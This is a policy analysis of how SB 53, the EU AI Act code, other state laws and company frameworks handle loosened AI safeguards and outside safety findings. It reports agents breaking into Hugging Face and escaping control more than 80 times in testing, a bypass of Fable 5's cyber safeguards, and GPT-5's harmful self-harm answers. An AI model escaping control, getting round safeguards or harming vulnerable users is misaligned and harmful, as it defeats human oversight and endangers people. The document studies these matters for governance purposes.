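California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

The law covers only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. The law therefore hardly applies when a developer loosens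 a filter to allow textbook questions about measles, but it might apply if the filter starts allowing detailed laboratory advice. ChatGPT's mental-health restrictions fall outside the law, however many people they affect.

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the protections that apply once a model reaches them, and the use of outside assessors. The developer decides what to promise on each topic.

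SB 53 requires the developer to review its framework every year. If the developer makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Requiring a justification is more useful than only requiring the developer to show what changed. The deadline is less helpful, because the law appears to let a company relax a rule days before a release, as Anthropic did before Claude Opus 4, and publish its reasons three weeks after the model is out.

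A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must list basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require a catch rate or any other measure of how well the safeguards work.

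Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. These rules cover only documents that the law requires, and only information that was originally in them. Anthropic did not have to mark the missing catch rate in its August announcement as a redaction, because it published the announcement voluntarily.

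A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### Applying SB 53 to a looser classifier

Suppose a company retrains the classifier that screens questions to a model so that it blocks fewer biology questions, but doesn't change the model's weights or name, or the company's published framework.

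The 30-day duty probably does not apply. In its framework, a company typically commits to a level of protection, for instance that safeguards will make it hard for a novice to get help with a known pathogen. The new classifier changes only how the company meets that commitment. The answer would be different if the framework specified the classifier's threshold or listed the blocked subjects.

SB 53 probably doesn't require Anthropic to publish the written rules it uses to train its biology classifier, even when it rewrites them, because the law requires the published framework only to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. But the law defines a framework as a company's "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and the classifier rules might fit that description. If they did, rewriting them would modify the framework, and Anthropic would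 have to publish them.

The company owes a new transparency report only if it has substantially modified the model. The law's wording suggests that changing a separate classifier does not count, because the classifier is part of the product around the model. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training, and its examples of modifications are fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which alter the model itself. Another California law, on training data, applies to substantial modifications of a "system or service", so legislators had a broader phrase available and did not use it here.

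The broader reading is also defensible. SB 53 describes an AI model as a "machine-based system" that works out from its input how to generate output, and a user who gets an answer instead of a block has received different output. The transparency report must also list general restrictions on use, so if a developer lifts one of them, the published report is out of date on something the law requires it to cover. The narrow reading fits the text better, but a court could reasonably choose the broader one.

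In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether a modified model needs a new report. Its framework must describe how it determines when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law firm's summary, likewise treats this threshold as the developer's to define.

Two companies can therefore make the same change and only one of them have to publish a new report. Suppose both retrain a filter and its catch rate falls from 99% to 80%. One company must publish a report because its framework counts any change that makes dangerous answers noticeably easier to get. The other doesn't have to, because its framework counts only further training of the main model. A fixed trigger like the one Abraham and Bucknall propose for changes to components would stop developers from choosing which changes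 count.

SB 53 can forbid a dangerous loosening of safeguards even when it doesn't require the company to disclose it. The company must comply with its own framework, and a filter that misses one in five harmful requests may not provide the protection the company promised there.

### The rule against misleading statements

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers may not make such statements about their compliance with their frameworks either. Both bans cover blog posts and interviews as well as required reports.

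It applies to Anthropic's assurance in August that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful requests. There is no sign that the assurance was false. But if a company's tests had shown that the share of harmful requests triggering its classifier fell from 99% to 80%, the same assurance would be true but arguably misleading, since most readers would take it to mean that little had changed.

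The law prohibits making misleading statements, which does little about silent updates because a company that announces nothing makes no statement. It is unclear whether leaving an outdated statement online counts as making a misleading one. For example, a system card may describe a filter accurately in June but inaccurately in August, after the filter has changed.

The law also exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic published its February 2026 Risk Report after SB 53 took effect, while its staff wrongly believed that the biological-weapons classifiers were running on contractors' traffic. That belief would probably satisfy the good-faith requirement. Whether it was reasonable is more debatable, because nobody had checked for months that the classifiers worked on that traffic.

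The transparency report would not have covered the contractors' access, because SB 53 does not count access as deployment if its main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Much of the contractors' work was of that kind.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the same group of models that California regulates. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code or by another method. Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the code.

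Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a signatory writes a Framework for the whole company and a Model Report for each model. In the Model Report, the company explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable and what conditions would make that explanation fail. Signatories also recognise the importance of "continuously assessing" whether their protections work.

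A signatory must assess its Framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the Framework is no longer adequate or is not being followed. Each updated version comes with a log of what changed and why. A new classifier would not normally require an update, for the same reason as in California.

The company must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". The code's examples include serious incidents and material changes in the model's capabilities or use. If the company undermines its case by deliberately changing the model, it must finish a new assessment before it releases the change.

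Suppose a company accepts the risk in its Model Report because its filter stops at least 95% of harmful test requests. It could replace a filter that stops 99% with one that stops 97%, and that argument would still hold. If the new filter stopped only 80%, the argument would fail and the company would have to update the report, even though the model's weights had not changed. The code therefore suits loosened safeguards better than SB 53 does, because a change in the level of risk triggers the update. It works less well if the report says only that the safeguards are robust, without a figure, since the company can then maintain that they still are.

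The company is also the first to judge whether its argument still holds with a looser filter. If it decides that the argument holds, the regulator may hear nothing until the next routine update. The code requires these updates every six months for a company's most capable models, with some exceptions.

Most of this information goes only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Office receives new versions of the Framework and Model Report within five business days, generally without redactions. Companies publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. For example, the AI Office might read in a Model Report that a filter's catch rate fell from 99% to 97%, while the public reads that the company revised its biology safeguards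 and still considers the risk acceptable.

| Duty | What sets it off | Who receives the result | Does a looser classifier set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: publish the changed framework | A material change to the framework | The public, within 30 days | Probably not |
| SB 53: publish a transparency report | A new or substantially modified model | The public, by the time of release | Depends largely on the developer's definition |
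| EU Code: update the Framework | A Framework that is inadequate or out of date | The AI Office in full; the public in summary where necessary | Probably not |
| EU Code: update the Model Report | A seriously weakened case for accepting the risk | The AI Office in full; the public in summary where necessary | Yes, if protection falls far enough |

The Commission could not enforce these rules during their first year. It gained that power on 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), five days before Anthropic loosened Fable 5's filter. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

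The AI Office's power to demand information may matter more than the fines. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the Office can demand documents and information, obtain access to a model and order a company to correct a problem. It could ask Anthropic for the catch rates of Fable 5's old and new classifiers without first proving that the company had broken a rule. Members of the public can also file complaints with the Office, and people who work with AI companies can report violations confidentially.

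But the Office has to know what to ask about, and it has few people to find out. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. The Office is even less likely to learn of a changed filter, which leaves far fewer traces than a break-in.

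### How OpenAI reads both sets of rules

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both the framework that California law requires and the public summary of a fuller framework in Europe. OpenAI also treats its European Model Reports and Californian transparency reports as the same kind of document. When it launches a model, it publishes details of the assessments in system cards or other reports.

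For models "subject to the EU AI Act", OpenAI promises to update those reports if the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. Its examples are further training that changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that increase risk, and serious incidents. Weakening a filter is not among them, but the promise would still apply if doing so materially undermined that basis.

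OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. Loosening a classifier does not change the model's capabilities, so the review could miss it unless OpenAI separately checked whether its safeguards had weakened.

OpenAI's document has no explicit test for when a model is "substantially modified" under California law. The closest passage describes "light touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or believes a model's risk profile has materially changed. OpenAI could argue that this passage, together with the European rules, meets California's requirement. But a reader of the whole document could not predict whether OpenAI would publish a new report in California after loosening a filter.

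A company could write one clear rule for both the EU and California. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on SB 53, includes a section on updating model reports.

When OpenAI changes the framework itself, its legal department oversees the process and helps decide which updates are necessary. Material changes then go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI's Irish company. This review gives more people a chance to object, but it covers only changes to the document. The framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate" safeguards, and many different filter settings could meet that standard.

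For each model, OpenAI also records why it accepts the remaining risk and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. The framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing those conditions, which outsiders could use to judge which loosened safeguards to worry about. If one condition were that the biology filter's catch rate falls below a certain level, outsiders could ask whether an announced reduction in blocks had pushed it below that level.

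### SB 53's first tests

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 concerned how to interpret a safety framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classified as a High cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required at that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it could do.

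OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any doubt before the release, and that it could not prove the model was unable to work that independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on indirect tests.

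If the critics' reading was right, OpenAI loosened a written rule by reinterpreting it on the day it released the model. SB 53 requires a company to justify amending a rule, but a company that says it is only clarifying the rule may avoid that duty. OpenAI did publish its interpretation, so Calvin and others could compare it with the original text. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

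Since the dispute, OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. A complaint about missing safeguards would now have to start from that framework's promise of "appropriate" safeguards. OpenAI still publishes the Preparedness Framework, and misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk could still break the law.

The law's next test came in July, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Late amendments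 had limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis from September 2025.

The public would learn little from the reporting rule even if the threshold were lower. Reports go to the state's emergency services office and are exempt from public-records requests. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) notes that the office will publish anonymised yearly summaries from 2027. A loosened filter would appear in these summaries only if it had led to an incident.

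California opened a formal investigation into OpenAI over Hugging Face in August and served a subpoena on the company in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued on 16 November. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The unfair-competition law also covers business practices that break other laws, so the state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly.

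The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes" safeguards while training and experimenting with its models, and that it misled the public by claiming to run these experiments under strict control. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with published material and redacted messages.

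OpenAI disputes the picture these allegations give. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the state was singling the company out over a problem every major AI lab had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged conduct. If the state wins, general laws against deceiving the public may do more to deter misleading safety claims than SB 53's $1 million penalties.

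### Is publication enough without verification?

Some critics think SB 53 relies too heavily on companies' own accounts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53 omitted the audits, as the law firm ZwillGen notes. A transparency report must state the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and a developer can comply by stating that none did.

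Supporters answer that lawmakers need evidence before they can write good technical rules. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes the law as a way to gather that evidence without halting the technology's development. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, argued that it would turn practices that leading companies already followed into commitments backed by fines. That helps when a company is tempted to drop a voluntary practice because a competitor has.

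Ziosi and colleagues (2026) develop this defence in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank. They say that because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law trusts them to design their own protections and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" but accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined AI companies or the Californian office that receives incident reports, so they know the system well but are not all independent of it.

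This defence works better for new models than for loosened safeguards. When a developer releases a model, it has to publish something that outsiders can compare with their own tests. When it changes a filter between releases, SB 53 may not require a document that outsiders can check, in which case lawmakers never get the evidence that supporters hope to collect.

Whistleblowers can fill part of this gap. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public safety. An engineer who knows that a new filter catches far fewer dangerous requests may qualify. But if the company's framework allows the change and the danger is uncertain, her report may not be protected.

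### New York, Illinois and Washington

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. It takes effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the amended law requires public reports for new and substantially modified models, so it is also unclear whether changing a classifier would require one. The new office could make this clearer by telling companies how it interprets "substantially modified."

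Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups the three states together because all of them regulate through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, found that stricter state bills had mostly failed, while laws that resembled what companies already did had passed. That helps explain why all three laws stay close to the companies' existing practice of reporting when they release a model.

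Congress could replace the California, New York and Illinois laws. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the US government wants a national framework to displace the states' separate rules. In November 2026, policymakers were still debating what that framework should contain. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the main requirements of the three state laws into federal law and then bar the states from adding their own, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) calls "reverse federalism". Under the proposal, Congress would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that evaluates advanced models.

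A single federal standard would spare companies from following several similar laws. It could also extend the gap in disclosure rules for loosened safeguards to the whole country and prevent states from closing it. Anthropic has proposed that federal law require developers to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. That would do little to clarify when developers must disclose loosened safeguards unless Congress also decided whether replacing a classifier counts as a substantial modification.

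In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside AI companies, and government power to block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures mainly cover training and new models, but an evaluator inside the company could compare an old filter with its replacement instead of relying on the announcement.

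David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Regulatory capture is when companies shape regulation for their own benefit, often through rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. The objection has some merit for resident evaluators and compulsory waiting periods, which would be expensive for a new company. It is much weaker for a duty to publish a dated notice and two pairs of error rates when a developer loosens a filter, because a good developer would already have measured those rates and a revenue threshold like California's would exempt small companies.

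## Must a developer answer outside findings that bear on the change?

No AI law requires a developer that loosens a safeguard to respond publicly to outside findings, even those that bear directly on the decision. An outside finding is a result, produced by someone other than the developer, that bears on a model's risk or its safeguards. Examples include a security researcher's report to the company, a watchdog group's test of a product, or a paper by scientists who have never used the model.

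People who want a company to "answer" a finding may mean different things. They may want someone competent inside the company to read it and decide whether it changes the company's view of the risk. They may want the company to reply to the finding's author. Or they may want the company to explain publicly, when it announces the change, how the finding affected the decision or why it did not.

A company can do any of these without the others. It can study a paper closely without contacting the scientists, or thank a researcher for a report and then ignore it. The duty to consider is the easiest to defend, because nobody can judge a risk well while disregarding evidence about it, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to check.

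### What current rules require

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring developers to consider outside findings. Companies that sign it agree to gather information beyond their own tests, for example by reviewing the literature. If what they find seriously undermines a model's risk assessment, they must update the report they send to the AI Office. The code doesn't require companies to reply to a finding's author, but it protects outside evaluators who get access from a company. If these evaluators follow the company's disclosure policy, the company may not retaliate against them for publishing, and it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

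California's SB 53 requires large developers to let certain employees report dangers anonymously and to update them every month on the investigation. An outside researcher with the same evidence has no right to such updates. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, but a scientific paper or a failed safeguard test rarely qualifies as one.

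Company frameworks mostly cover advice that the company asks for. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for outside testing and expert opinion, and Anthropic's policy sets rules for external reviews of its Risk Reports. In June 2026 Anthropic went a little further by promising to "quickly investigate, triage, and notify appropriate government counterparts" when someone identifies a significant way around its safeguards. This obliges Anthropic to consider the finding and notify the government, but Anthropic promises nothing to the person who found the problem or to the public.

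### A test of relevance

A developer cannot discuss every new biology paper each time it adjusts a filter. Three questions can narrow the field:

- Does the finding concern the same hazard as the safeguard?
- If the finding is right, would it alter the justification that the developer gave for the change?
- Did the developer know of it, or would a competent search have turned it up?

A finding about the same hazard deserves internal consideration even if the other two answers are no. A public response demands more of the developer and is reasonable only when all three answers are yes. The wording about a competent search matters because a company could otherwise escape the duty by not looking for findings.

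### The AI-designed bacteriophages

The journal *Science* published a candidate for this test on 6 August 2026, the day before Anthropic announced its looser biology filter for Fable 5. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reported the first complete virus genomes designed by a generative AI model and shown to work in the laboratory. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria and are harmless to people.

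The team used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on DNA instead of text. Their template was ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes and about 5,400 letters of DNA that biologists have studied for decades. They trained the models further on about 15,000 genomes from its family. They then generated thousands of candidates and used software to keep genomes that looked complete, seemed likely to infect the same bacterium as ΦX174, and differed somewhat from known phages. The researchers selected 302 designs and were able to build 285, of which 16 (5.6%) produced working phages. Seven of the 16 had picked up further mutations.

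A mixture of these phages and ΦX174 overcame two strains of bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, one after a single round of growth and the other after two. A comparable mixture of natural phages had still failed to do so after five rounds. This makes the work promising for medicine, because bacteria also evolve resistance to the phages that doctors use against them.

People dispute how much the models really designed. The blogger eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the method to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, then giving it the opening line and being impressed by what follows. Some of the results support this comparison. Designs 98–100% similar to a natural genome worked up to 46.2% of the time, far more often than the rest. But the designs also survived many more changes than chance would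 allow.

| Mutations that alter a protein | Designs tested | Designs that worked | Expected if the mutations were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 5 | 60.0% | 2.3% |
| 25–50 | 42 | 26.2% | 0.1% |
| 50–75 | 14 | 14.3% | About 0% |

Random mutation is an easy baseline to beat, because a model can reuse changes that already work in natural genomes. But 13 of the working genomes had mutations that the researchers could not trace to any known natural sequence, so the models were evidently doing more than copying ΦX174, though the genomes stayed close to it.

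### Should Anthropic have mentioned the phages?

Anthropic's announcement did not mention the paper. One reason to think it should have is that the company had cited virus design when it blocked most biology questions in June. Specialised biological models are hard to use without training, but RAND, a research organisation, warns that AI agents may weaken this barrier by operating the models for people who lack the expertise. Evo 2 is openly available, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* points out, so nobody can easily restrict it now, and a filter on the agent that runs it may be one of the few barriers left.

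Anthropic had its own evidence on this point. At launch, it reported that Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5, could choose and run protein design tools without human help and match or beat skilled operators. In July, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief on the risks of combining the two. In September, *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) noted that biosecurity assessments had mostly tested language models and biological models separately.

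However, a specialised genome model designed the phages, and Claude played no reported part. Fable 5 still blocked virology and molecular design after the update, and the people who gained access were asking about symptoms and school-level biology. The phage study also provides little evidence about viruses that infect humans. The developers of Evo 2 had left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data, and King and colleagues report that this stopped the original model from designing them.

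Experts disagreed about how worrying the study was. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, Jordi García Ojalvo, a systems biologist at Pompeu Fabra University, said he saw less risk here than from ordinary language models, because scientists must test each design in a laboratory and most designs fail. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University were more concerned, according to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026). But the remedy they proposed was a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Anthropic's chief executive had already signed an open letter, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), that called for such a law.

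The paper passes two parts of the relevance test. It concerns the same broad hazard, the design of dangerous viruses, and Anthropic very probably knew of it, because the researchers had posted a first version in September 2025 and Anthropic has staff who work on biological weapons risks. It fails the part on justification because findings about phages have no bearing on Anthropic's reason for the update, which was that the filter had become better at telling everyday questions from dual-use ones.

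On this test, Anthropic had a duty to consider the paper but not to discuss it in public. The scientists had not reported anything to the company, so it owed them no reply. It would still have helped if Anthropic had added a sentence confirming that the block on "molecular design" covers requests to operate genome models as well as questions about biology.

The answer would change if Anthropic opened molecular design to the public. It is already less clear for the Life Sciences Verification Program, whose participants get more permissive biology safeguards for professional research. If Anthropic widened that program, its announcement should explain how the company weighed the use of its models with tools like Evo.

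### The finding that took Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Amazon researchers had found a way round some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. According to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*, Amazon reportedly took the findings to Anthropic first, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is also said to have discussed the issue with US officials. The US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models.

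Anthropic disputed the finding's importance from the start. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that company officials told the administration that the method was relatively simple, worked on other models and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. In a public statement, Anthropic added that its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained about them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had seen Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

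Anthropic then spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It found that several weaker models could produce the same results. It still trained the stricter cybersecurity classifier and published its block rate of over 99% for the reported technique. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

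This finding easily passes the relevance test. It concerned the same model and the same hazard, Anthropic had the report, and the company had cited the strength of those safeguards to justify releasing Fable 5 to the public. Anthropic considered the finding, worked with the researchers and responded publicly with a figure. It still considered the problem minor, which shows that a company can answer a finding without accepting its critics' conclusions.

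But Anthropic could not sell its best model until it had satisfied the government, and few outside findings come with such pressure. The episode is therefore better evidence of what a company can publish in three weeks than of what it will publish voluntarily. It also shows that a response can be excessive, because if weaker models could do the same work, programmers put up with the new classifier's extra false positives for very little gain in safety.

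### The watchdog study of GPT-5

An earlier case falls between these two. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online harms, published *The Illusion of AI Safety* on 14 October 2025, the same day Sam Altman announced looser mental-health restrictions in ChatGPT. CCDH's researchers had tested GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o, with 120 prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drug use. They judged 63 of GPT-5's answers harmful (53%), compared with 52 of GPT-4o's (43%). GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of its answers, and GPT-4o did so in 9%.

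The difference in harmful answers could be due to chance. If the two models were equally safe, two independent samples of 120 answers would differ by that much about 15% of the time. The difference in encouragement is far too large to be due to chance, but an offer to keep talking is not harmful in itself and may even help someone in distress.

OpenAI responded that the study did not reflect improvements it had made in early October, including an updated GPT-5 and parental controls. It also pointed out that CCDH had used the programming interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections. Both points were fair, but neither showed how the updated ChatGPT would handle the same prompts. CCDH also had good reason to worry about that summer's version of GPT-5, which scored poorly on the mental-health tests OpenAI published two weeks later.

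A study suggesting that the newest model handled such conversations badly bears directly on Altman's stated reason for relaxing the restrictions, which was that OpenAI had mitigated the serious risks. OpenAI may not have seen the study before Altman's post, so it would be unfair to fault the post for omitting it. But OpenAI had time to respond fully before it relaxed anything. The most convincing response would have been to run CCDH's 120 prompts on the updated ChatGPT and publish the results.

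### How software makers handle reports

Software companies once had a similar problem. Researchers who found a security flaw could publish it at once, which exposed users to attack, or tell the maker, which might ignore them or threaten to sue. The industry settled on a compromise called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The researcher reports the flaw privately, and the maker acknowledges the report, then assesses and fixes the flaw. The details then become public, usually with credit to the researcher.

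A deadline makes this work, because makers know that the researcher can publish when it passes. Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers, gives a maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the update. If not, the team publishes anyway. Since 2025 it has also announced, within about a week of each report, which company and product the flaw affects, without describing the flaw. The 90-day limit is a convention, and CERT/CC, a long-established coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 45 days.

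The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turns much of this custom into law. From December 2027, makers of software and connected devices must have a disclosure policy and a contact address for reports, fix flaws without delay, and publish information about them once an update is available. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours.

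How far the act applies to AI safeguards is uncertain. It covers the servers behind a product such as a phone app, but generally not a service that people use only through a website. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A filter's failure to block an answer to a dangerous biology question may not fit that definition, even if someone caused the failure deliberately.

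AI safeguards are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a flaw completely, but retraining a classifier to stop one trick may leave variants of it working and block more harmless requests. A deadline can still apply, as long as the developer reports how much protection the repair achieved instead of declaring the problem solved.

Scientists have already tried the approach in biology. In the Paraphrase Project, a team led by Microsoft's Eric Horvitz showed that AI could help design toxic proteins that DNA-order screening systems failed to detect. The team treated this as a security flaw, helped strengthen the screening, and then published the work in Science in October 2025.

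### Why drug makers have to go looking

Coordinated disclosure begins when someone sends a report, so it does not cover a case like the phage paper, whose authors had no reason to write to Anthropic. American drug law also covers findings that no one sends to the company. The Food and Drug Administration requires a company with an approved drug to promptly review information about side effects "from any source", including the scientific literature and unpublished papers. If a side effect is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it to the agency within 15 calendar days.

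Inspectors can check whether a company meets this duty to consider reports, because the rules require it to have written procedures for handling them and to keep its records for ten years. A company can report a side effect without accepting that its drug was the cause, so it has less reason to argue about weak evidence before passing it on. The company has no general duty to tell the report's author what it concluded.

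The rules for changing drug warnings are also relevant to loosened safeguards. A company can usually strengthen a warning immediately, on its own initiative, and have the regulator review the change afterwards, but it generally needs approval before weakening one. The regulator therefore sees new evidence before patients lose the warning.

The diabetes drug rosiglitazone shows why outside findings matter and how they can mislead. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials in *Effect of Rosiglitazone on the Risk of Myocardial Infarction* and found that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher among patients taking the drug. The FDA added a prominent warning that year and severely restricted the drug in 2010. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a new review of a large trial did not confirm the higher risk. Ignoring the 2007 study would have been reckless given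 what doctors knew at the time, but the study did not settle whether the drug caused heart attacks.

An AI developer could copy the record-keeping with little effort. Its staff would log the significant findings they had reviewed, note in a line whether each one changed their assessment, and check the log before loosening a safeguard. A regulator or outside reviewer could then ask to see the entry on the phage paper. But even the drug rule would probably not have required Anthropic to report that paper, because a company has to review evidence about its own drug, and the phage paper is more like a study of another company's drug.

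### Flaw reports for AI

Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed adapting software's flaw-reporting system to AI and extending it beyond security holes. They define a flaw as any condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a system's explicit or implicit policies on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that encourages self-harm would qualify even if no attacker was involved.

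Under their proposal, researchers would use a standard form to record the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates, and how severe and common it seems. Developers would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith. A coordination centre would pass reports to every company affected, because a trick that works on one model often works on others. The form would have helped with the CCDH study, since OpenAI and CCDH could have agreed from the outset on which version and interface the results described.

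Developers have since adopted some of this, mainly for cybersecurity. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws, where researchers can submit ways around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. In early 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard promise of legal protection for good-faith AI research, which companies can adopt. Many researchers still lack such protection, and most of the developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied restrict benchmarking in their terms of service.

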